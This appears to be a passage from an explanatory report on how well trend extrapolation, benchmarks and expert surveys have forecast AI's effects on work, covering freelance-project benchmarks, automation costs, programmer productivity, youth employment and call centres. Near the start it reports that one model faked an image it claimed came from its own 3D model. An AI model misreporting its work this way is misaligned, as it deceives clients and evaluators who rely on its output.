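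Part of the jump came from a better set-up. The newer models had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised each draft until it approved the draft or the budget ran out. The older models did not have all of this. But Claude Opus 4.8 had the same new tools and scored 8.3%, about half Fable 5's score, so the model clearly mattered too.

The scores also predate the autumn's models. The best score has probably risen again, because many projects require AI to operate programs with a mouse and keyboard, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes this as a particular strength of the new model.

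The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human judges with an AI judge tuned to match human verdicts on earlier models. The AI judge put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, while human judges had accepted only 6.3% of its work. The AI judge seems to have trouble with the same things as the models it judges. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that was supposed to come from its 3D model, and a judge had to open the 3D file to notice. A forecaster who relied on the AI judge would have seen a much steeper rise than the one that happened.

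Success on these projects did not fall with length, so the Center for AI Safety did not calculate time horizons for them. The MIT study also found a flat curve. In GDPval, however, AI did best on tasks under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. Task length is a useful measure of difficulty for software, but apparently not for every kind of work.

### One generation of models, three very different scores

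The three tests scored models from about the same time.

| | MIT study | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI must do | Answer a short written scenario | Produce a piece of professional work | Complete a freelance project |
| Median human time | 2.75 hours | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| What counts as success | Usable without editing | At least as good as a professional's | At least as good as a freelancer's, and acceptable to a client |
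| Best result for models of 2025, to October | Just over 70% | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Later result | None | 83% (March 2026) | 15.8% (June 2026) |

In late 2025, a forecaster estimating when AI would do 90% of office work could have started from 70%, 48% or 2.5%, depending on the proxy. The choice of proxy affects the forecast much more than the choice between a straight line and an exponential.

Success rates have also risen at different speeds on different tests. Log-odds allow a rough comparison between tests with different starting points. In the MIT study, the log-odds of success rose by 0.41 a year. On GDPval they rose by about 1.2 a year between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and by about 3.5 a year between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. On the Remote Labor Index they rose by about 3 a year between October 2025 and June 2026.

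The MIT rate may be lower partly because the study's raters were less consistent, or because a short written answer leaves less room to improve. GDPval may exaggerate recent progress if OpenAI trained its models on similar work. Even so, GDPval scores improved about three times as fast after August 2025 as before. If improvement in the MIT study sped up by the same factor, AI would reach 98% on 90-minute tasks in early 2028 instead of late 2032. The 2030 projection is hard to treat as an upper bound because scores rose so quickly on both tests that include newer models.

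### When automation is worth paying for

A reliable system may still cost more than the workers it would replace. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated how often this was true of computer vision, software that interprets images. They identified 414 tasks in American businesses that such software might do, such as inspecting products for damage. These tasks accounted for 1.6% of all pay. The researchers asked workers how accurate a replacement would have to be, estimated the cost of building and running it for five years, and compared that with the cost of the workers' time.

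Companies would have found it worthwhile to automate vision tasks that make up only 23% of the pay for such tasks, or 0.4% of all pay. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* (2024) reports that 80% of vision tasks were technically feasible to automate. Most of the difference came from the cost of adapting a system to each business.

Svanberg and colleagues describe a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year. Even the cheapest system they considered, with free data and computing, would cost $165,000 to set up and about $123,000 a year to maintain. Over five years, at their discount rate of 5%, the bakery would spend roughly $720,000 to save $65,000 in wages. A company would need around 55 bakers to break even on that system, or more than 200 if it paid the full cost of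 a typical one.

If every system had been as cheap as the cheapest one, the share of pay worth automating would have risen from 23% to 49%. Svanberg and colleagues found that costs have to fall exponentially for this share to grow linearly, because the remaining tasks are in ever smaller companies or take up ever less of a worker's day. So a forecaster who correctly predicts an exponential fall in the price of AI should expect only a linear increase in the work worth automating.

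These figures reflect costs in January 2024 and assume that each company pays for its own system. Today the bakery could send photographs to a general-purpose model and pay for each one, although someone would still have to install the camera and act on the results. An update, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), puts the share worth automating at about 11% if each company builds its own system, and much higher if the whole economy shares the cost. The fall from 23% to 11% isn't a trend, because the new study counts only the part of each task that involves looking at something. Neil Thompson, who worked on the 2024 study and the MIT study of job tasks, still thinks the fixed costs of setting up AI favour large companies, according to *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs* (Lorica, 2026).

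Running the AI can be expensive too. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per freelance project. If every project had used the full $150 and 15.8% had succeeded, each success would have cost about $950, compared with the $633 the average freelancer charged. Most projects stayed under the limit, so the actual computing cost per success was lower, but that excludes the cost of having a person check which projects succeeded.

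## Programmers and call-centre workers since 2022

Programmers and customer-service workers have used AI heavily since soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers can therefore compare changes in these workers' output and jobs with what trends in AI ability implied.

### What the ability curves implied

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reports that the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in open-source software that AI systems try to fix, rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. Extending that rise in log-odds for another year gives a score above 99% for 2025. METR's trend line, in which the time horizon doubles every seven months, implies slower progress, from about three and a half minutes in November 2022 to about four hours in June 2026.

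Neither curve measures the number of jobs. Forecasting that requires an assumption about employers, and the simplest is that they stop paying people for work AI can do. Most helpline calls last minutes, while a programming project can last weeks. On this assumption, call-centre jobs would have started to disappear in about 2023, and programmers would have lost much of their routine work by 2026.

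Some heads of AI companies expected something similar. In May 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI could wipe out about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. That July, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Federal Reserve audience that some kinds of jobs would be "totally, totally gone", and gave customer support as the clearest example (Sellers 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*).

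### The trial that found a slowdown

METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 to find out how much AI speeds up skilled programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

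The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and economists and machine-learning researchers predicted cuts of almost 40%. Instead, the tasks took 19% longer with AI. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Forecasts based on programmers' estimates of their own speed could therefore get even the direction of the effect wrong.

METR's time horizons help explain the slowdown. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about 50 minutes is based on how long tasks take people who are new to a project. For developers who know a project as well as those in the trial did, it corresponds to only 3 to 10 minutes of work.

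METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new developers 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and the returning developers' interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more.

The true saving is probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. Suppose all tasks are equally long, developers held back a fifth of them, and AI would have halved the time on those. A measured saving of 4% would then correspond to a true saving of about 13%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off more people. It calls the new figures very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up,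 but says in its *Progress Report* (2026) that newer models speed developers up materially. As more programmers come to depend on AI, it gets harder to find people willing to work without it for comparison.

### Doubled output at one company

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

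The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company therefore hit its target in the tenth month, and the announcement was unusually accurate for a forecast with a date attached. However, the officer had chosen the measure, and the company put no limit on spending on AI tools. Spending on one of those tools, Claude Code, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

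To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and subtracted the change in output among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, to about 1.5 times the earlier level. The rest of the doubling happened in early 2026 for all developers at once. Better models or automated reviewers could have caused it, but so could something unrelated to AI. AI therefore raised the company's output to between 1.5 and 2.09 times its earlier level.

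The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. In code projects started since 2022, using AI raised output by 44%. In older projects the gain was 12% and could have been due to chance.

Reviewers couldn't keep up with the number of pull requests, which more than tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that software reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented on far fewer pull requests. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure would miss problems that take years to appear. The researchers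 consider their estimates an upper bound for the industry, because few companies are so well placed to benefit from AI.

### From written code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, then compared output at each stage of the work after developers had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

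| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

An example shows how the gain can shrink this much. Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, 36 of them spent writing code and 64 spent reviewing it, coordinating with colleagues and preparing the release. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast, the 36 hours become 13 and the release takes 77 hours, so the team can produce 1.3 times as many releases. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the release would still take 64 hours, and the team could produce only 1.56 times as many.

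In this example the team can move the hours it saves to other steps. Demirer and colleagues use a model in which people's effort at each step stays fixed. If AI multiplies the output of one step by *A*, the output of the next step is multiplied by

[θ*A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how much the next step depends on what it receives, and σ measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate that σ is 0.25, so ρ is −3. If θ is 0.5 at every step, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21% at the next step and 9% at the one after. With unlimited code, the gains would be only 26% and 10%.

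So a forecaster could be right about the exponential growth in coding ability and still greatly overestimate its effect on finished software. Most of the gain arrives with the first doubling, and further improvements in coding add little until the later steps speed up too. Those steps could speed up suddenly. The company in He and colleagues' study had already handed much of its reviewing to software, and a team that did the same for coordination and testing would remove more of the 64 hours.

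Demirer and colleagues also looked at four places where people get software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. The new apps may be poor, or customers may not have found them yet. The data leave out software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

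### Fast uptake and weaker hiring of young programmers

Programmers took up AI quickly. By the end of 2024, they were writing about a third of new software functions in the United States with its help, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. Agents that can write whole pull requests became common only in 2025, but *Agentic Much?* (2026) estimates that 16% to 23% of 129,134 GitHub projects used them. Across all occupations, 46% of Americans in one survey were using language models at work by mid-2025. Dial telephones and electric motors spread much more slowly, although the survey measured use by employees, not whether employers had reorganised work around the tools.

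If AI were replacing programmers, their employment should have fallen, and it has for the youngest. The first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, published in August 2025, found that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak. The study uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The latest revision, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), covers between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month and ranks occupations by how many of their tasks language models could do or speed up.

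| Workers in the payroll sample | Change in jobs, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Ages 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |

Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with that of other young workers (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The losses came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and occurred mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mainly use AI to support their own work.

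These figures allow an early check on Amodei's forecast. Losing half of a group of jobs in five years at a steady pace means losing about 12% in eleven months. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the shortfall for young workers grew from 15% to 19%, a loss of just under 5% relative to the other group. That is less than half the forecast pace, even among the workers who seem most affected. The losses could still speed up before 2030.

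Programming jobs were also declining before AI could do much programming. ADP Research found that the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. The best SWE-bench score in 2023 was 4.4%, so AI probably didn't cause most of that decline.

### Call centres

AI has had a smaller effect on call centres than Altman expected. In a 2025 study, an AI assistant helped customer-support workers resolve 15% more problems an hour, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). If every call centre had gained that much and the number of problems had stayed the same, employers would have needed 13% fewer workers.

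The actual fall has been smaller. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce data company Revelio Labs in October 2026, reports that global call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier, and the most recent fall was the steepest. A forecaster who extended the employment trend at the end of 2023 would have predicted growth, while one who assumed AI would replace workers as soon as it could do their work would have predicted a far larger fall.

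Employment in the industry has kept growing in the Philippines, a major centre for this work. Contact centres and related businesses there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, reaching 1.68 million. But in 2022 the industry aimed for 2.5 million outsourcing jobs by 2028, and it now expects between 1.85 and 2.14 million. Its association blames AI, changes in what buyers want and foreign competition. A Straits Times columnist thinks the gap is partly because the old target was too ambitious.

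Sellers also reports a projection by the research firm Cavell that the number of human agents worldwide will grow from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million in 2029. Cavell estimates that there would be 1.9 million more without automation. Lenta.ru (2026) reports that another research firm, Forrester, expects that half of call-centre workers could lose their jobs to AI by 2030.

| Figure | Period | Change per year |
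|---|---|---|
| Revelio's count, worldwide | December 2023 to 2026 | About −2% |
| Cavell's projection, worldwide | 2025 to 2029 | +2% |
| Forrester's forecast | Mid-2026 to the end of 2030 | −14% |
| Philippine target set in 2022 | 2025 to 2028 | +10% |
| Revised Philippine range | 2025 to 2028 | −1% to +4% |

The number of customer service representatives in the United States fell from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, or about 4%, according to Contact Center Pipeline (2026). Forrester's forecast requires this decline to become about seven times as fast almost immediately, while Cavell's requires it to reverse, unless the two firms are counting different workers.

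Gartner (2026) found that 31% of 321 customer-service leaders surveyed in autumn 2025 had laid off frontline staff because of AI or planned to by early 2027. But Gartner also predicts that by 2030 resolving a customer's problem with generative AI will cost more than $3, more than many offshore workers cost today. If so, AI that is good enough to handle the calls could still be too expensive to replace the cheapest workers. Altman said in May 2026 that he was "delighted to be wrong" about how quickly AI would displace jobs.

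### The wider job market

AI's effect on jobs across the whole economy is small or absent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of widespread displacement. In June 2026, Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment, and the International Labour Organization concluded that large-scale displacement remained limited.

Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in December 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in a typical month. Some companies may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The count also excludes reduced hiring, which seems to be the main way AI has affected young workers.

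There is contrary evidence even for new graduates. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, had worried that 2026 could bring graduates their highest unemployment rate in years. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used government survey data for June, July and August and found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one did not change this result.

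Both findings could be true because Fairlie and Wu measured unemployment, while the payroll study measured how many young people worked in particular occupations. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop lowers the number of young programmers without raising unemployment. Similarly, dial telephones closed off jobs for young operators, but their employment rate held up because they found other work.

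### Interest rates and offshoring

Higher interest rates are one of the main alternatives to AI as an explanation for weak hiring. The Federal Reserve raised rates steeply from March 2022, which made it more expensive for technology companies to expand just as ChatGPT arrived. Goldman Sachs found that job growth has slowed since the second half of 2022 in industries more exposed to AI automation, according to a Korean news report by Newsway (2026). The slowdown began at about the same time as the rate rises, so timing alone can't separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates.

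The age pattern is better evidence for an AI effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the gap for young workers after controlling for each occupation's exposure to interest rates, and after excluding technology companies and computer occupations. The gap has also kept growing long after interest rates peaked. But it shrinks when they control for how much education each occupation requires, it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and some of the divergence began before generative AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused.

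Offshoring is a bigger problem for the call-centre evidence. When a company moves its helpline from Ohio to Manila, American employment falls, possibly for reasons unrelated to AI. Global call-centre employment should be less sensitive to such moves, and it has fallen too. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment tracked other office employment before ChatGPT and has lagged behind it since. Offshoring is therefore unlikely to explain the whole decline, though it could still explain the American part.

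AI may also be causing some of the offshoring. The economist Emma Harrington, quoted in Fortune, thinks AI makes it easier to trade labour between countries by reducing language barriers. An earlier tool that translated eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. If Harrington is right, AI could be reducing call-centre jobs in rich countries and adding some in the Philippines. A study that removed the effect of offshoring would then also remove part of the effect of AI.

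## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasters

Unlike the individual predictions Altman and Amodei made about AI and jobs, a survey combines the views of hundreds or thousands of people, and averaging should cancel some of their individual mistakes. Researchers have polled AI specialists about human-level machines since the early 1970s, and enough of the shorter-range forecasts have passed their target dates to check their accuracy.

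### Older dates for human-level AI

Before the large surveys, most dates came from individuals. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good predicted an "ultraintelligent" machine by 2000, and in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec gave 2010, according to *Timeline of AI timelines*. Good has missed by at least 26 years on a 35-year forecast and Moravec by at least 16 on a 22-year forecast, so both errors are already about three-quarters of the lead time.

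Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third of the predictors expected it 15 to 25 years after they made their prediction. Experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts, and then-current predictions looked much like ones that had already failed. If people tend to pick a date that feels comfortably far away, their predictions are weak evidence of when human-level AI will arrive.

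Small polls gave very different answers depending on who was asked. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College where the organisers asked the audience when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Only 18% chose a date within 50 years, while 41% chose a later date and 41% chose never. In January 2011, people at a conference on the impact of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2050. People who attend such a conference are more likely to expect AGI.

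### How the AI Impacts surveys work

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, has tried to avoid this problem by contacting everyone who recently published at leading AI conferences, or a random sample of them. It ran very similar surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the last two. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

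| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Years ahead | 45 | 38 | 24 |
| Even chance that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Years ahead | 122 | 142 | 93 |

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, then averaged the curves. The date in the table is the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

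This is not the same as averaging people's dates. Suppose one researcher gives an even chance within 10 years and another within 100, and both curves have the simplest gamma shape. The combined chance after *t* years is

½(1 − 2^(−*t*/10)) + ½(1 − 2^(−*t*/100))

which reaches 50% after 26 years, although the average of the two dates is 55 years. The method gives more influence to people who expect AI soon, so 2047 is not the date a typical researcher would name.

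AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) got replies from 15% of the people it contacted, helped by a $50 reward. Grace and colleagues found no sign that this low rate distorted the results much. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were less likely to reply, but citation counts made no significant difference to the predicted dates. However, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected machines to outdo people at every task 11 years sooner than other respondents did. Only 7.6% of respondents had given a great deal of thought to the timing, so most of the answers were probably quick guesses by people whose expertise is in building AI.

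### Two questions, 69 years apart

The two questions in the table should have nearly the same answer, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do the tasks that make up every occupation. Yet the 2023 dates are 69 years apart, and the gap was more than 60 years in the earlier surveys too. For both questions, respondents were told to think about "feasibility, not adoption", though Sarma and colleagues treat the later date as including deployment.

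Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they list some differences between the questions:

- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- People who got the question about occupations first had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away.
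- Some people may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or considered adoption despite the instruction.

Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent had to reconcile the answers. The averages conflict in other ways too. Respondents expected AI researchers, a single occupation, to be automated later than the point at which machines could do every task better than people. When they named a job that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing or mathematics, the group that includes their own.

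The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success, and the other half gave the chance of success within a set number of years. The first format gave a forecast of 17 years until machines outdo people at every task, and the second gave 34. The 2016 answers also differed by format. The median respondent said 10 years when asked when AI would have an even chance of writing a top-forty song, but gave only a 27.5% chance when asked how likely this was within 10 years. Grace and colleagues give both formats equal weight because they don't know which is more accurate.

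They also used the survey to make a simple trend extrapolation. Respondents estimated how much of the gap between AI and human ability in their own area had closed since they started working there. If a fifth of the gap closed in five years, the remaining four-fifths would take another 20 at the same pace. The median extrapolation reached human level in 19 years, or about 2042. That is close to the survey's date for tasks and 74 years before its date for occupations. But the extrapolation relies on respondents' impressions of progress, and it assumes a constant pace, although 60% of respondents thought progress had sped up.

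None of these dates can be scored yet. The 2016 respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2025. That didn't happen, but this is only weak evidence against their forecast, which gave a 90% chance that it wouldn't.

### Scoring the milestones

The surveys also ask about narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could, if it chose, get AI to do it within a year. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored the 32 tasks from the 2016 survey against what AI had done by 2023, then did the same for the 2022 survey. These are some of the results.

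| Task | Even chance by, 2016 survey | Even chance by, 2022 survey | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple sorting code in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer factual questions better than an expert with web access | 2021 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a good school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
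| Beat the best players at the game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

The 2016 respondents did well. Alexander judged that AI had reached 11 of the tasks. The respondents' predicted dates for these tasks were off by 2.6 years on average, about a third of the average lead time of 7.7 years. That is as accurate as extrapolating the cost of a technology. (Alexander's two lists disagree about whether AI had reached two of these tasks. Without those two tasks, the average error is 2.2 years.) The large errors were all predictions that were too late, with AI reaching six tasks four or five years before the predicted dates.

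These 11 tasks leave out forecasts that were much too early, because those were for tasks AI hadn't yet done. Another six tasks were due by 2023 but still undone, including Angry Birds, which respondents had been 90% sure of. Counting those, Alexander found about as many forecasts too early as too late. Some of the six may already have been feasible, because the question was about what laboratories could do if they tried, and few were trying to win at Angry Birds.

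*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, from the research group Rethink Priorities, uses the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The study also scored altered versions of the forecasts. It found that AI had achieved 10 tasks by February 2023, compared with about 9 implied by the forecasts.

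| Forecast for the 32 tasks | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The 2016 answers | 0.21 |
| Every date 1.5 times further away | 0.26 |
| Every date 1.5 times closer | 0.29 |
| The same dates, shuffled between tasks | 0.31 |
| A 50% chance for every task | 0.25 |

The 2016 answers beat all the alternatives in the table, so the respondents were about right on the overall pace. But a forecaster who gave every task the same 28% chance, which also implies nine successes, would have scored 0.22, so by this measure the respondents showed little skill at picking which tasks AI would reach. The scoring penalises them a little because it rounds their probabilities down. The result also depends on how close cases are judged. If AI had passed the history essay test by then, as Alexander thought, their score would have been 0.24, almost the same as the score from giving every task a 50% chance.

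The 2022 survey's forecasts were much less accurate. AI could do nine of the tasks earlier than respondents expected, and none later. Alexander's judges thought that ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, completed five tasks that respondents had expected to take 4, 5, 5, 9 and 10 years. Respondents also predicted that AI would reach the poker milestone in 2027, although a program had beaten top players in 2019. The predicted order of the tasks was nearly useless too, since its correlation with the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2.

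Alexander's explanation is that people give a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five years for something hard but possible. Such a habit produces good forecasts only when tasks happen to be about that far away, as they often were in 2016. By 2022, many of the tasks were only months away. Between the two surveys, the forecast date for the median task moved three years later, half the time that had passed. Only 45 of the roughly 740 respondents in 2022 had also taken part in 2016, so few were knowingly revising an old answer.

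In the 2023 survey, the forecast dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. The task with the latest date was solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without human help. An earlier version of the paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives that date as 27 years ahead, or 2050, which is three years after respondents expected machines to outdo people at every task. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve such a problem.

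These milestone dates can't be compared with trend extrapolations. In 2016, nobody had yearly scores for how well AI wrote history essays or folded laundry, so there was no trend to extrapolate.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 with 169 people. Some were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease. Others were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting competitions, mostly on geopolitics. Many of the questions were about quantities with historical data. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the forecasts on those questions.

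AI progressed much faster than either group expected. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
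| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four surprises all went in the same direction, but faster progress in language models probably caused all of them, so they are weaker evidence against the forecasters than four independent errors would be. Still, the superforecasters gave the olympiad result a chance of about 1 in 43, and they did worse than the AI specialists in every row of the table, so their skill at geopolitical questions didn't carry over to AI.

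The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the specialists expected $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

The Institute compared the forecasters with two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters, including the superforecasters, failed to beat either rule. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have been slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

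This is the most direct test of surveys against extrapolation outside energy, where experts also did worse than simple models. A large weakness is that many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly or rare events that didn't happen, which suit both simple rules. The comparison pools all 38 questions, so good results for extrapolation on slow-moving questions could hide bad ones on AI.

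Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make predictions and earn points for accuracy, can also be compared with Laplace's rule of succession, a simple rule that estimates an event's probability from how often it has happened before. Alexander reports that Metaculus beat the rule by 1.25 points on 1,373 yes-or-no questions, but by only 0.88 points on the 56 about AI. The margin may have been smaller on the AI questions because they were harder.

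### One-year forecasts of benchmarks and revenue

Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. In a survey by the website AI Digest around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted where AI would be at the end of the year. Most were early in their careers. Half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, much sooner than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results.

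| Question | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research engineering (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
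| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

For two of the benchmarks, there is some evidence of how extrapolation would have compared with the forecasters. Extending the rise in log-odds on SWE-bench from 2023 to 2024 gives a score above 99% for 2025, as the last section calculated. The forecasters' 88% was much closer to the actual score, perhaps because many of them expected scores to level off at around 90%. On Cybench, extrapolation might have done better. Epoch AI thinks the forecasters' predictions were too low partly because they relied on a feeling that the tasks were hard instead of extending the existing trend.

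Revenue is the best measure in the table of how much people use AI, and both methods underestimated it. Many forecasters extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, but revenue grew by a factor of 4.8. The survey had also given them an out-of-date starting figure. The companies' revenue was running at about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. Tripling that gives $19.2 billion, which is closer than the median forecast but still more than a third too low.

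Forecasting well one year also doesn't guarantee forecasting well the next. Ajeya Cotra placed third among the 421 forecasters, but her January 2026 forecast for that year's longest AI time horizon now looks more than three times too low.

### Panels on AI's economic effects

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a permanent panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Since June 2025 the Institute has repeatedly surveyed the same AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters, so it can see how they change their minds. Panellists also explain their reasoning. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, compared with about 16 minutes for the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a round from April and May 2026 that asked again about the date of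 AGI.

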